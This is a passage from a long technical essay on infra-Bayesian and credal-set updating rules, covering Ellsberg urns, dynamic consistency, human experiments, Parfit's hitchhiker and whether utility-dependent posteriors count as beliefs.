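|---|---|---|---|
| f-Bayesian, worst outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Prior-by-prior conditioning | the bet's own updated value | 1/3 | 0 |
| Infra-Bayesian | the actual payoff, c | 1/(1 + 2c) | 2c/(1 + 2c) |

The best plan is to bet on red if c is below one half and on blue if it is above. Under each of the first three rules, the agent bets on the same color whatever the value of c, so it abandons its plan for some values.

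### Choosing which distributions to keep

Hanany and Klibanoff wanted agents to follow their plans without giving up credal sets. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, and its plan determines which ones. Their main example is a milder version of the urn, in which red still has a probability of 1/3 but blue has a probability between 1/4 and 5/12. After learning that the marble is not yellow, an agent that conditions every distribution gives red a probability between 4/9 and 4/7, and bets on red regardless of what yellow would have paid.

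Hanany and Klibanoff's agent updates according to what it had planned. If it planned to bet on red, it can drop the distributions that make blue more probable than red, which leaves a range of 1/2 to 4/7 for the probability of red. If it planned to bet on blue, it can drop those that make red more probable, which leaves a range of 4/9 to 1/2 for red. In general, the agent keeps at least one distribution under which its plan is at least as good as every available alternative that agrees with the plan outside E. It may keep other distributions if the plan does at least as well after E under them as under that one.

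The chosen plan and the evidence don't always determine the update. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that the agent must also consider which other plans were available. The original urn shows why. Suppose yellow would have given a payoff of 0.4, and the agent planned to get 0.6 on red and 0.4 on blue. In one problem, the agent could have gained one unit of payoff on blue for each unit it gave up on red. In another, it could have gained two. The plan is best in both problems. Raising the payoff on blue above 0.4 doesn't improve the worst case, since the urn may hold yellow marbles instead of blue ones, and lowering it below 0.4 loses the agent more than it gains on red.

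To stay with this plan, the agent needs an updated set in which the lowest probability of red is exactly 1/2 at the one-for-one rate and 2/3 at the two-for-one rate. No credal set meets both conditions. An infra-Bayesian agent can use the same updated belief, the one for c = 0.4, in both problems, and it strictly prefers the planned payoffs in each.

The constant b, which the earlier economics lacks, lets the agent evaluate any option inside E, including one it hadn't thought of when it made its plan, as long as the payoffs outside E stay the same. The agent can also keep updating, whereas a worst-case agent that uses an f-Bayesian rule with an intermediate f leaves the family of credal sets after one step. Kosoy and Appel's version for policies also covers environments that react to what the agent would have done elsewhere. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent instead chooses between payoffs in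 states of the world that its choice doesn't affect.

Infra-Bayesianism doesn't change the ranking that Machina and Schmeidler's rule gives, and it doesn't help the agent find out what g was. Kosoy and Appel's consistency theorem assumes the worst-case rule and doesn't justify it. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived that rule in 1989 from axioms about preferences.

### An opponent who hears the news

Grünwald and Halpern, approaching the problem from statistics, question whether there is any inconsistency to remove. They describe two games in which the agent plays against a bookie who gains whatever the agent loses. In the early game, the bookie chooses a distribution before both players see the evidence, and in the late game, the bookie chooses it afterward.

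In the early game, the agent should follow the plan with the best guarantee. In the late game, it should condition every distribution and apply the worst-case rule to the result. In each game, the same strategy is right before and after the agent sees the evidence. The conflict in the coin game arose because the agent planned for the early game and then acted as if it were in the late one. Evidence can harm the agent in the late game because the bookie sees it too and may make better use of it.

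Most agents don't face a bookie, so they have to decide which game resembles their situation. Someone who filled an urn yesterday can't change its contents after today's draw, which makes the early game a better model. The late game is a better fit for a rival who hears the same news and can still change tactics. On this account, the infra-Bayesian update is right when the agent is uncertain about something already settled. If an opponent can still react, the update is wrong, and the agent should have included those reactions in its original set.

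Conditioning is optimal in the early game if the set is rectangular. Grünwald and Halpern also found a condition under which the agent can ignore the evidence. Suppose a doctor knows how common each disease is but knows nothing about how a new test relates to them. The set then includes a distribution in which the test result is independent of the disease. Under that distribution, a treatment plan that uses the result is no better than choosing treatments at random in the same proportions. No plan can therefore guarantee more than the best plan that ignores the test. The theorem also holds when the disease rates are unknown, as long as the set contains, for every possible rate, a distribution in which the test is independent of the disease.

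In some problems, the agent should neither ignore the evidence nor rely on conditioning alone. Grünwald and Halpern's example is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks door 1 of three, knowing that a car is equally likely to be behind each. The host knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, and offers a switch. If the car is behind door 1, the host can open either of the others, and the contestant doesn't know how the host chooses between them. Always switching wins with probability 2/3 however the host chooses, while ignoring the host and staying with door 1 wins with probability 1/3.

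According to Grünwald and Halpern, a contestant who conditions will pick one of the two closed doors at random. But the conditional probability that the car is behind the other closed door ranges from 1/2 to 1, so switching guarantees a 1/2 chance of winning, the same as picking at random. The contestant may therefore switch but no longer has a reason to. An infra-Bayesian contestant who sees door 3 open also counts the car that switching would have won if the host had opened door 2. With that included, switching guarantees 2/3 and picking at random guarantees 1/2.

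Utility still matters even if the agent conditions a single distribution. Grünwald and Halpern show that a convex set always contains a distribution under which the best worst-case plan also maximizes ordinary expected utility. An agent that conditions this distribution will still rate its plan as one of the best, but the agent's losses determine which distribution this is. In the trading example, when the rate is one-for-one, it is the urn with equally many red and blue marbles. When the rate is two-for-one, it is the urn with half as many blue marbles as red.

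Conditioning is easier to justify if the agent wants accurate forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Grünwald and Halpern extend this to forecasts that are ranges. They require that, whichever distribution in the set is true, the actual probability over all the occasions when the agent announces a given range lies within that range. Always announcing "0 to 1" would meet this requirement, so they also require the ranges to be as narrow as possible. Every rule that meets both requirements conditions all the distributions, although sometimes on less than the agent observed. In the prediction problem with X and Y, for example, ignoring X keeps the forecast for Y = 1 at exactly 2/3, while conditioning on X widens it to "0 to 1".

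### Axioms that leave out the decision

In *Updating Sets of Probabilities*, Grove and Halpern (1998) looked for a justification of prior-by-prior conditioning that doesn't mention choices or payoffs. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had shown that two requirements imply Bayes' rule for a single distribution. The updated distribution must give the evidence a probability of 1, and the result must not depend on irrelevant details in how the agent describes the possibilities.

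For sets of distributions, these requirements rule out very little. Grove and Halpern list seven rules that satisfy both, including maximum likelihood and a rule under which the agent forgets everything except the latest evidence. They need five more postulates to single out prior-by-prior conditioning. One is that the order of the evidence doesn't matter, and another is that updating a set gives the same result as updating each member separately and collecting the results. Maximum likelihood can violate both of these postulates. Grove and Halpern find the full list less compelling than van Fraassen's two requirements, and they expect other rules to be appropriate in some circumstances.

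The infra-Bayesian update satisfies the postulate about order if g stays fixed. Its raw step also treats each member separately, but normalization depends on the whole set. A more basic difference is that Grove and Halpern's rules use only the original set and the evidence. Under any such rule, the updated set in the urn example is the same whether yellow pays 0 or 1, so a worst-case agent can't follow its plan in both cases. Their axioms therefore can't settle whether an agent should take the payoff for yellow into account, because they apply only to rules that don't use it.

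### Is dynamic consistency worth having?

The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that agents should give up consequentialism. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child. Her daughter wins the toss. A consequentialist would ignore what might have happened, so she would be back where she started and would want to toss again. Machina thought it reasonable for the mother to stop, since her son has already had his chance. Likewise, an agent that bets on blue as a hedge against an urn with few yellow marbles has a reason to keep the bet when the marble turns out not to be yellow.

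Other economists keep consequentialism and accept that the agent may later want to change its plan. In consistent planning, which Marciano Siniscalchi developed from work by Robert Strotz in the 1950s, the agent foresees its later choices and treats them as constraints, so it doesn't adopt a plan that it knows it will abandon. However, this approach can make information harmful to the agent.

With the urn at c = 1, an agent that must bet before learning whether the marble is yellow bets on blue and guarantees an expected utility of 2/3. If it will learn this first and condition prior by prior, it knows it will bet on red, which guarantees only 1/3. It would therefore give up as much as 1/3 of a unit of utility to avoid the information. The amount depends on the payoff and the width of the credal set. For this urn, it is (2c − 1)/3 when c is above one half and zero otherwise. In Hanany and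 Klibanoff's milder urn, the amount is only 1/12 at c = 1.

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein considered such behavior absurd. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment* (2009), they argued that anyone who treats Ellsberg's choices as rational must accept either an aversion to information or a sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs. They also complained that the "beliefs" in these models lack a useful notion of updating. In their view, people make Ellsberg's choices because they apply a sensible habit in the wrong place. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged it, so declining is often wise.

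Siniscalchi replied that paying to avoid information needn't be irrational. An agent that expects to depart from its plan later has a reason to commit itself now, and information can undermine the commitment. This makes the behavior understandable, but the agent still ends up with a lower guarantee than one that can follow its plan.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) offer another way to keep consequentialism. Their agents evaluate bets by working backward from the end, and the updated value of a bet depends only on its payoffs within the observed event. The tradeoff is that the agents may care about when they learn something, even if the timing doesn't affect what they receive.

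An infra-Bayesian agent has no reason to pay to avoid free information, as long as nothing else reacts to its being informed. It can plan to ignore the information, and it will follow that plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's other criticism does apply to it, because a payoff for yellow that it can no longer receive determines its bet. Machina, however, disputed that such a payoff is irrelevant. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation of Ellsberg's choices is a weaker objection to infra-Bayesianism, because Kosoy and Appel's main reason for using credal sets is that an agent can't describe its whole world.

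### What people do

Experiments can show which principle people follow, but not whether they should follow it. In *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment* (Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort, 2009), subjects followed consequentialism more often than dynamic consistency. That experiment asked subjects to imagine receiving information. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2021), 157 subjects in Rotterdam received real information and were paid according to one of their choices.

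A bag held 200 numbered cards, half of them odd and half even. Each half contained 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, with the same unknown split between blue and yellow. Subjects chose one winning color for odd cards and one for even cards, and drawing a winning card paid €10. Choosing blue for one and yellow for the other guaranteed exactly 67 winning cards whatever the split, while choosing red for both gave 66. Subjects then learned whether the drawn card was odd or even and chose a color again.

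Suppose an agent using the worst-case rule has chosen blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones, then learns that the card is odd. If it conditions prior by prior, it switches to red, because there may be only one blue card among the hundred odd ones. An infra-Bayesian agent also counts the yellow even cards it could have won with. It therefore stays with blue, which guarantees 67 winning cards out of 200, while switching to red guarantees only 33.

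Bleichrodt and colleagues used separate bets to classify 51 of the subjects as averse to unknown probabilities. Of these, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. Among those who had hedged with blue and yellow, 17 switched to red after learning the card's parity, and four stayed with their color.

The 47% figure probably understates how often such people abandon a hedge. Some subjects had chosen red for both odd and even cards, although that gave them one fewer winning card. They could then stay with red and satisfy both principles without having hedged. If such choices don't count as evidence of dynamic consistency, only 17.6% of the 51 satisfied it, close to the 14.5% that Bleichrodt and colleagues report for the earlier experiment. The mistake cost only about five cents on average, so subjects had little reason to think hard about it. They also didn't know they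 would choose again, so the experiment can't show whether they would have planned around a change of mind.

Other experiments try to distinguish people who foresee such changes from those who don't. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* sorts subjects into three types. Resolute subjects, the type closest to an infra-Bayesian agent, carry out their original plan. Naive subjects fail to foresee that they will abandon it, and sophisticated subjects plan around their later choices. The data reject Bayesian updating for more than half of the subjects. Most of the subjects who liked or disliked unknown probabilities were sophisticated, and only a few were resolute.

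In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues (2023) had subjects divide €40 between two boxes. One box was then selected at random, and subjects divided the money they had put in it between two more boxes. They could estimate the odds only by watching colored squares change on a screen. A significant proportion were resolute, sophisticated or ordinary expected-utility maximizers, and so showed no inconsistency. Short-sighted choices were slightly more common when no money was at stake.

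The consistent types are harder to tell apart. When Caferra and colleagues tested their method on simulated subjects, it correctly identified every short-sighted subject, but only 68% of the resolute ones and 60% of the sophisticated ones. It classified 30% of the sophisticated subjects as resolute, so such an experiment may overstate how many people keep to a plan they would now rather change.

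## Does the dependence come from being part of the world one models?

Economists came across the off-event utility while studying bets on urns. Kosoy and Appel reached it from a different problem, that of agents too small to model the world they live in. Their route suggests that an agent's beliefs depend on its goals because the agent is part of its world. The argument has five steps:

1. An agent that is part of its world cannot model that world completely.
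2. It should therefore believe only partial regularities and leave the rest open.
3. Partial beliefs don't give it a single expected utility to maximize, so it should seek guarantees, which means using the worst-case rule.
4. It should be dynamically consistent.
5. Its update therefore needs its utility function.

In their introduction, Kosoy and Appel listed embedded agency among the more speculative applications of infra-Bayesianism. They never claimed that the update depends on the utility function because the agent is part of the world it models.

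### A limit on computing power

An agent can't hold an exact model of a world that contains the agent. Even when the agent is cleanly separated from its environment, an exact model of the environment may take more computing power than the agent has, as Kosoy pointed out in reply to a summary that made embeddedness the central problem. For example, a forecaster who only watches the weather on a screen still can't simulate every molecule of air.

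Other agents cause the same difficulty. In an example from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the predictor Omega has a perfect model of Bob. If Bob also had a perfect model of Omega, it would include Omega's model of Bob, so Bob would have a perfect model of himself. In Filan's interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had developed a way around this, called "reflective oracles", which lets agents include one another among their hypotheses. Kosoy considered the method fragile because the agents have to agree in advance on the type of oracle and the type of prior.

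So the argument really starts from limited computing power, which embedded agents share with almost every other agent.

Limited agents have a good reason to hold partial beliefs, but a Bayesian can sometimes learn a partial regularity too. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), David Matolcsi discusses a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian method that considers every computable hypothesis and favors the simple ones. Suppose the even-numbered bits of a sequence are all the same and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. The method eventually predicts the even bits with near certainty, even if no computer could produce the odd bits and so no hypothesis it considers describes the whole sequence. When Matolcsi wrote, nobody knew whether the method would also succeed if the even bits were noisy.

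No real agent can run Solomonoff induction, because it is uncomputable. A version with limited computing power would again have to assume that the whole world has low computational complexity, a belief that Kosoy called dogmatic. An infra-Bayesian agent has to assume only that the universe has some simple properties that take little compute to evaluate and that it can exploit.

### Why plan for the worst?

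Kosoy defends the worst-case rule because it gives guarantees. A set of hypotheses is learnable if one way of behaving does nearly as well as possible under each of them, given enough time. If the agent's hypotheses are learnable and the true environment satisfies one of them, the agent's long-run expected utility will be at least about as high as the best guarantee available under that hypothesis, whatever else is true of the environment.

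The best-case rule gives no comparable guarantee. Suppose the agent knows only that option A is worth between 0.4 and 0.9, and option B between 0.5 and 0.6. An agent using the worst-case rule picks B and is sure to get at least 0.5, while one using the best-case rule picks A and may get only 0.4.

Kosoy also said that the worst-case rule can express virtually any guarantee an agent might want, and Appel later published a theorem along these lines. The theorem is about an agent that rates how satisfactory each expected utility would be in each environment. The agent might demand a lot in easy environments and settle for little in hostile ones. It then chooses the policy whose lowest rating is highest. Under mild conditions, the worst-case rule selects the same policy for some infra-Bayesian belief.

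This result lets the worst-case rule apply more widely, but the belief the rule uses reflects which guarantees the agent wants as well as what it knows. One reader asked Kosoy whether some fact about reality should determine the agent's set. Kosoy answered that a credal set is the claim about reality that the true distribution is in the set. A general infradistribution instead gives a lower bound on expected utility that varies with the true distribution. Kosoy compared it to a fuzzy property, which a distribution can have to varying degrees.

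Kosoy has noted that some natural classes of hypotheses remain learnable if the agent replaces the worst-case rule with one that ranks policies by a fixed weighted average of their lowest and highest expected utilities. This rule doesn't generally remove the dependence on utility. In Ellsberg's urn, the preferred bet still changes when the payoff for yellow passes one half, unless the weights are equal, in which case the two bets always tie. Kosoy has also pointed out that minimax regret reduces to the worst-case rule if the agent's hypotheses may depend on its utility function. That moves the dependence from the update into the hypotheses.

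### How much do the guarantees guarantee?

Matolcsi concluded that the general performance guarantees proved by 2023 were "pretty weak", though this was before the regret bounds of 2024 and later. Kosoy had proved that some broad classes of hypotheses are learnable. One such class consists of problems with finitely many states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does. But a policy can do well under every hypothesis in such a class and still behave foolishly in an environment that the class describes poorly.

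In Matolcsi's example, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, and it expects the worst from everything it can't model. When it finds a coin in its pocket, it has no plan for such good luck and touches the stove to celebrate.

In a comment, Kosoy gave a numerical example that shows why the worst-case rule permits this. In terms of the stove, suppose that the agent loses 1 on each day with bad news, nothing on a day with good news, and 0.1 each time it touches the stove. It knows nothing about when good news will come. If it never touches the stove, its worst case is bad news every day, a loss of 1 per day. Suppose instead that it touches the stove only on days after good news. Murphy can make it do so only by sending good news, which spares the agent a loss of 1 and adds a loss of 0.1. The worst case is still bad news every day, so both policies have the same guarantee.

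A more informative hypothesis can rule out such behavior, even if it describes the environment only in part. Matolcsi shows this with square-free numbers, which are not divisible by any square greater than 1. Suppose bad news comes on exactly the square-free days, and the agent touches the stove every day for as long as the news fits this pattern. The full pattern may be too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses. But suppose one of them is that all days divisible by 4 or 9 bring good news, with everything else left open. With the costs from the stove example, Murphy then has two relevant options:

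| Murphy's choice | Days with bad news | Average cost of the news | Average cost of the stove | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news whenever the hypothesis allows | 67% | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Bad news on square-free days only | 61% | 0.61 | 0.1 | 0.71 |

Murphy does more harm by following the square-free pattern, so this agent has a worse guarantee than one that leaves the stove alone. A near-optimal policy under the hypothesis can't behave this way.

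Matolcsi considers this an improvement on classical learning theory, whose guarantees hold only if the hypothesis class contains a full model of the environment. But the agent still needs hypotheses that account for most of the good things that happen to it, and Matolcsi doubts that anyone can say which class is rich enough and still fits inside a realistic agent. One proposed solution is to add hypotheses that limit the average harm from everything unrelated to the stove. Matolcsi objects that the average has to cover some period. If the period is fixed, an environment with longer and longer runs of bad events will violate the limit. If it is the agent's whole life, the agent can't test the hypothesis without using up much of its life.

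Kosoy replied that any agent has to explore to learn, and that early chemists may have looked foolish too. A natural learning algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. Matolcsi answered that the agent in the example had already explored and been burned many times. Kosoy granted that low regret doesn't by itself rule out touching the stove, and looked for a stricter requirement. One candidate was that the agent's behavior should converge to a policy that would still be optimal if the environment were slightly noisy. Kosoy then noticed that two hypotheses can both be true even when no single policy is optimal for both, and tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior can never finish learning that the stove always burns.

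The defense of the worst-case rule is therefore only as good as the agent's hypotheses, which is a serious limitation for an agent whose main problem is that it can't describe its world.

### The urn has no embedded agent

Being part of the world does strengthen the case for dynamic consistency. Kosoy told Filan that in some problems with predictors, an agent that follows classical decision theory would bind itself to a plan in advance if it could. An agent that can rewrite its own program may be able to do this, which would give it a reason to become an agent that follows its plans.

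But the off-event utility follows from consistency without any assumption about the agent's place in the world. In the coin game, the agent could work out either environment by hand, and the coin doesn't react to anything it does. In the urn, the agent lacks only one ordinary fact, the number of blue marbles. Even with a perfect model of itself, it would still need to know what drawing yellow would have paid.

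An embedded agent can also avoid the dependence. If nothing in its environment responds to its policy, it can condition a single distribution, however inaccurate, and the off-event utility will cancel. Another option is to keep a credal set and use the unanimity rule. Embeddedness therefore gives an agent a reason to hold the kind of beliefs that produce the dependence, but it does not itself produce the dependence in the coin game or the urn.

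### An environment that responds to the policy

The off-event utility can matter even if the agent has no Knightian uncertainty. In Parfit's hitchhiker, each policy comes with a single probability distribution, so Murphy has nothing to choose. With Appel's numbers, a traveler who would pay has a 99% chance of rescue, and one who would refuse has a 1% chance.

With death worth 0, the best plan was to pay. A traveler who applies ordinary conditioning in the city compares 0.4 for paying with 0.5 for not paying, and refuses. The driver foresees this refusal, so such a traveler will probably die in the desert.

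Now let death be worth d instead of 0. The two policies are then worth

paying: 0.99 × 0.4 + 0.01 × d

refusing: 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × d

| Utility of death (d) | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.396 | 0.005 | pay |
| 0.20 | 0.398 | 0.203 | pay |
| 0.39 | 0.400 | 0.391 | pay |
| 0.41 | 0.400 | 0.411 | refuse |

Paying is better only if d is below 0.391/0.98, or about 0.40. In every row the traveler is alive, has the same evidence and faces the same two options, yet whether to pay still depends on how bad it would have been to die.

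The utility of death doesn't cancel because the driver responds to the traveler's policy. In the Bayesian calculation, the ruled-out branch contributed the same amount to every option. Here it contributes 0.01d to paying and 0.99d to refusing. More generally, suppose the evidence has probability p under one policy and p′ under another. The policies lead to utilities u and u′ if the evidence appears, and to w if it doesn't. The first policy is better if

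p × (u − w) > p′ × (u′ − w)

If p and p′ are equal and positive, this reduces to u > u′, and w has no effect. If they differ, w can determine whether the inequality holds.

The effect doesn't require a nearly perfect predictor. Suppose the driver is right with the same probability about both kinds of traveler. If death is worth 0, paying is better when the driver is right more than 5/9 of the time. If death is worth 0.3, the threshold rises to 2/3.

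A policy can also affect what happens in the other branch without affecting the probability of the evidence. In counterfactual mugging, an example Kosoy described to Filan, Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that would pay has an expected gain of $499,950, and one that would refuse has an expected gain of zero. The probability of heads is one half whether or not the agent would pay. But refusing would be better if the prize were below $100, so even after the agent has seen heads, its best choice depends on the size of the prize for tails.

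This kind of dependence is more closely connected to being part of the world. As Kosoy noted on AXRP, human brains obey the laws of physics, so a large enough computer could in theory predict what a person will do. An agent that runs on physical machinery can be predictable in the same way. But an agent can also be part of a world where nobody predicts it, or where nobody acts on the predictions. The off-event utility then cancels again if the agent has a single distribution.

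### Turning a predictor into a set of environments

Hypotheses in reinforcement learning normally describe how the environment reacts to actions the agent has already taken, so they can't directly express that a driver knows what the traveler will do later. Kosoy and Appel handle this with a credal set. The agent treats the driver's prediction as unknown and supposes that proving it wrong at any point would bring enormous utility. Murphy picks the worst case, and so avoids false predictions.

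With Appel's numbers and a utility of 100 for proving the driver wrong, the two policies have these values:

| Policy | If the driver predicts refusal | If the driver predicts payment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.396 |
| refuse | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.99 × 100 = 99 | 0.005 |

The worst-case scores match the original scores, so the method turns a problem about a responsive environment into one about a set of environments. The update depends on utility for the same reason as in the coin game.

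The translation can fail if the reward for proving the driver wrong is too small. With a utility of 1 instead of 100, paying still beats refusing but scores only 0.01, and Appel warned that an agent would get some similar problems wrong. The method also fails if the driver is perfect, even with an infinite reward. A traveler whom the driver expects to refuse then never reaches the city and cannot prove the driver wrong. The worst case is death under either policy, so the agent is indifferent. The perfect driver violates a condition that Kosoy and Appel call pseudocausality, which requires that what happens not depend on what the agent would do in a situation with probability zero. They can still represent the perfect driver with a belief function.

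### A different belief or a different choice?

The hitchhiker example shows that a good choice can depend on the off-event utility, but the traveler's beliefs need not depend on it. A traveler in the city is certain of being alive, whatever utility they assign to death. Travelers with different values of d can still agree that the chance of rescue was 99% for those who would pay and 1% for those who would refuse. They can keep these probabilities and change only how they choose, each following the policy that looked best from the start.

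Updateless decision theory is a proposal of this kind. Kosoy told Filan that it had no complete mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism, but the hitchhiker problem is simple enough to solve without one. The traveler only has to remember how likely rescue was under each policy and combine those probabilities with utilities when choosing. Ordinary conditioning fails here because it discards the probabilities of rescue. An update that mixes them with utilities is one way to keep them, but the example doesn't show that it is the only one.

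### Should beliefs answer to action?

Whether the result of such an update counts as a belief depends partly on what beliefs are for. Kosoy discussed this with Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, in the comments on a post about decision theory. Kosoy held that "epistemic rationality is subservient to instrumental rationality", so the standards for good beliefs should come from the standards for good action.

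Demski defended judging beliefs by whether they can be exploited. This standard comes from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method treats probabilities as market prices, which count as rational if no trader from a certain class can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Kosoy asked why an agent should care about such traders if its environment and utility function make the trades impossible. Demski accepted this as a weakness, but thought arguments about losing bets deserved some trust because they imply properties of belief that seem appealing for other reasons.

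Demski also defended radical probabilism, the view that a rational change of belief need not come from learning a definite piece of evidence. Someone may sleep on a question and wake up with a firmer view, without being able to name anything they learned. On this view, the infra-Bayesian update is too rigid in the same way as Bayes' rule, because neither covers beliefs that improve through thought alone.

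Kosoy replied that such a change is equivalent to an ordinary update on hidden evidence. In a framework Kosoy calls Turing reinforcement learning, an agent can run programs and treat their outputs as observations. Its beliefs about the physical world may then seem to change without evidence, when it has actually learned the result of a computation. Demski agreed that one can model the change this way but wanted a more general account of what makes a change rational, without specifying where the change came from. Demski also suspected that modeling a thinker could take much more computing power than doing the thinking.

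They also disagreed about whether human goals are fixed. Demski thought that people's preferences change as they deliberate, often in ways they endorse. Such an agent has no fixed utility function to use in the update. Kosoy found it fairly easy to imagine having a fixed utility function, apart from discounting the future inconsistently, and suggested that philosophical deliberation about values might be a show people put on for strategic reasons.

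Kosoy's objection to imaginary traders is strong, because an agent gains nothing from protection against bets that nobody can offer. But the objection doesn't show that utilities belong inside beliefs. An agent that stores probabilities and applies its utilities later may act just as well, as the traveler in the city can.

Kosoy said that a theory with all the good properties of infra-Bayesianism and a wider range of possible utility functions would be convincing. Demski agreed that logical induction isn't such a theory, but suspected that a broader theory contains both logical induction and infra-Bayesianism. Demski suggested a market with different buying and selling prices as a possible starting point. The gap between the prices resembles the interval of probabilities in a credal set.

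## Can beliefs still be stored, shared and learned separately from goals?

The traveler in the city could keep the probabilities of rescue and apply utilities only when choosing whether to pay. An agent with an ordinary credal set can handle all its observations this way, which suggests that its beliefs don't need to include a utility function.

### The prior and the record

An agent that has learned that a marble is not yellow can store the original credal set for the urn along with that observation. Neither includes what a yellow marble would have paid. When the agent has to bet, it uses the original set to evaluate its complete plans. If yellow would have paid 3/4, the plan to bet on blue has the better guarantee, so the agent bets on blue, as it would after an infra-Bayesian update. But like a Bayesian, it has used its utility function only to choose the bet.

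On this view, the infra-Bayesian posterior is a partly finished calculation of the best plan. It depends on the agent's goals because the best plan does, and this dependence seems strange only if we call the calculation a belief.

The credal set for the urn is the same whatever the agent wants. The agent's utilities only determine which member of the set is worst for a given plan. This also answers the objection, made by a commenter on Diffractor and Vanessa's introductory post, that Knightian uncertainty depends on the agent's utility function while logical induction does not.

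Going back to the original set can also lead to better choices. In the two-button urn example, it would have kept the agent from confirming a poor plan.

However, the argument requires a prior that doesn't already depend on utility. Plain credal sets meet this requirement, but some infra-Bayesian priors don't. In Appel's theorem about guarantees, the belief partly reflects which guarantees the agent wants, and Kosoy's reduction of minimax regret to the worst-case rule lets the hypotheses depend on the utility function.

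### What a posterior saves

Recomputing the whole plan can take a lot of computation. If an agent sees one of two signals in each round and then takes one of two actions, it has four deterministic policies for one round (as in the coin game), 64 for two rounds and more than a billion for four. It need not list them all, but the problem still grows quickly. After the first of four signals, an agent with a posterior has only 32,768 continuations to compare, but it must already have settled what it would have done after the other signal.

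Storing a posterior can also take less memory than storing a record of every observation, because the record keeps growing. Aryal and colleagues store their agent's belief as a finite list of a-measures, so the agent can update without working through the full tree of possible histories. Their method is for problems in which only what the agent has learned carries over from one round to the next.

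Engineers who design worst-case controllers want compact memories for the same reason. *On Robust Control of Partially Observed Uncertain Systems with Additive Costs* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2022) considers a controller that tries to minimize its highest possible total cost. The controller sees only part of the system's state and assigns no probabilities to disturbances. The paper defines what a summary of the controller's record must contain for the controller to choose as well as it could with the full record. In general, the summary must include, for each state the system might be in, the highest cost the controller may already have incurred.

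For example, suppose a robot doesn't know whether it is in a corridor or a yard, and can't measure the wear on its motor.

| Location | Wear so far | Extra wear from going left | Extra wear from going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Yard | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Going left leads to total wear of at most 6, while going right could lead to 8, so the robot should go left. If it remembered only the two possible locations, it would compare only future wear, with a worst case of 4 for left and 3 for right, and go right. A controller that minimizes expected cost could ignore past wear, because it adds the same expected amount to both options. According to *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023), a list of possible states is enough if costs depend only on the controller's own actions, because the past cost is then the same in all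 of those states.

So a worst-case agent's memory may have to depend on its goals even outside infra-Bayesianism, though for a different reason. The summary that Dave and colleagues describe contains costs from histories that are still possible, while the off-event utility comes from outcomes that the evidence has ruled out. Their controller can ignore ruled-out histories because its worst total cost is the highest of the worst totals in the separate branches, so lowering the worst total in one branch can never raise it.

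A memory that leaves out utilities may sometimes be good enough. One commenter doubted that agents with limited computing power need full dynamic consistency. Kosoy replied that the exact rule already provides it, but practical algorithms might use something simpler. Kosoy suspected that if an agent can always get from any state to any other, it would lose little expected utility by forgetting everything except its current state.

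### Two agents and one urn

Suppose Ana and Ben have the same credal set for Ellsberg's urn, and both learn that the marble is not yellow. A yellow marble would have paid Ana 0 and Ben 1, so after updating, Ana bets on red and Ben bets on blue.

Ana and Ben can share their prior and their data, but not their posteriors. If Ana adopted Ben's posterior, she would bet on blue, and her plan's guarantee would fall from 1/3 to 0. If Ben adopted Ana's, he would bet on red, and his plan's guarantee would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. Two Bayesians in their position could use each other's posteriors, however different their goals.

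Ana also cannot always convert Ben's posterior into her own. To save memory, each may store only the extreme members of the set that can determine a worst case. Ana then keeps the urn with no blue marbles and Ben keeps the urn with no yellow ones, so each has deleted the urn the other needs.

Ana and Ben could share part of the calculation before deleting or normalizing anything. For an urn in which blue has probability q, the evidence leaves a weight of 1/3 on red and q on blue, and removes a weight of 2/3 − q. These numbers are the same for both agents. Ana multiplies the removed weight by 0 to get her constant, and Ben multiplies it by 1. If the evidence had ruled out several outcomes with different utilities, they would also need to know how each distribution divided the removed weight among those outcomes, so they would have to go back to the original set.

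An agent whose goals change can compute the posterior that its new goals require if it has kept its prior and a record of its history. If it has kept only the old posterior, it may have lost information it needs to do this.

### Is the posterior a belief?

Statisticians have a similar dispute about updates that use a loss function. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, wanted to learn about a quantity such as a median without having to model the whole distribution that produced the data. They replace the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss l(θ, x), which measures how badly a candidate value θ fits an observation x:

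new weight of θ ∝ prior weight of θ × exp(−l(θ, x))

For a median, the loss is the distance between the candidate value θ and the observation x. Suppose the candidates 0 and 2 have equal prior weights and the first observation is 2. Their losses are 2 and 0, so their new weights are about 0.12 and 0.88. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the observation's probability, the formula becomes Bayes' rule.

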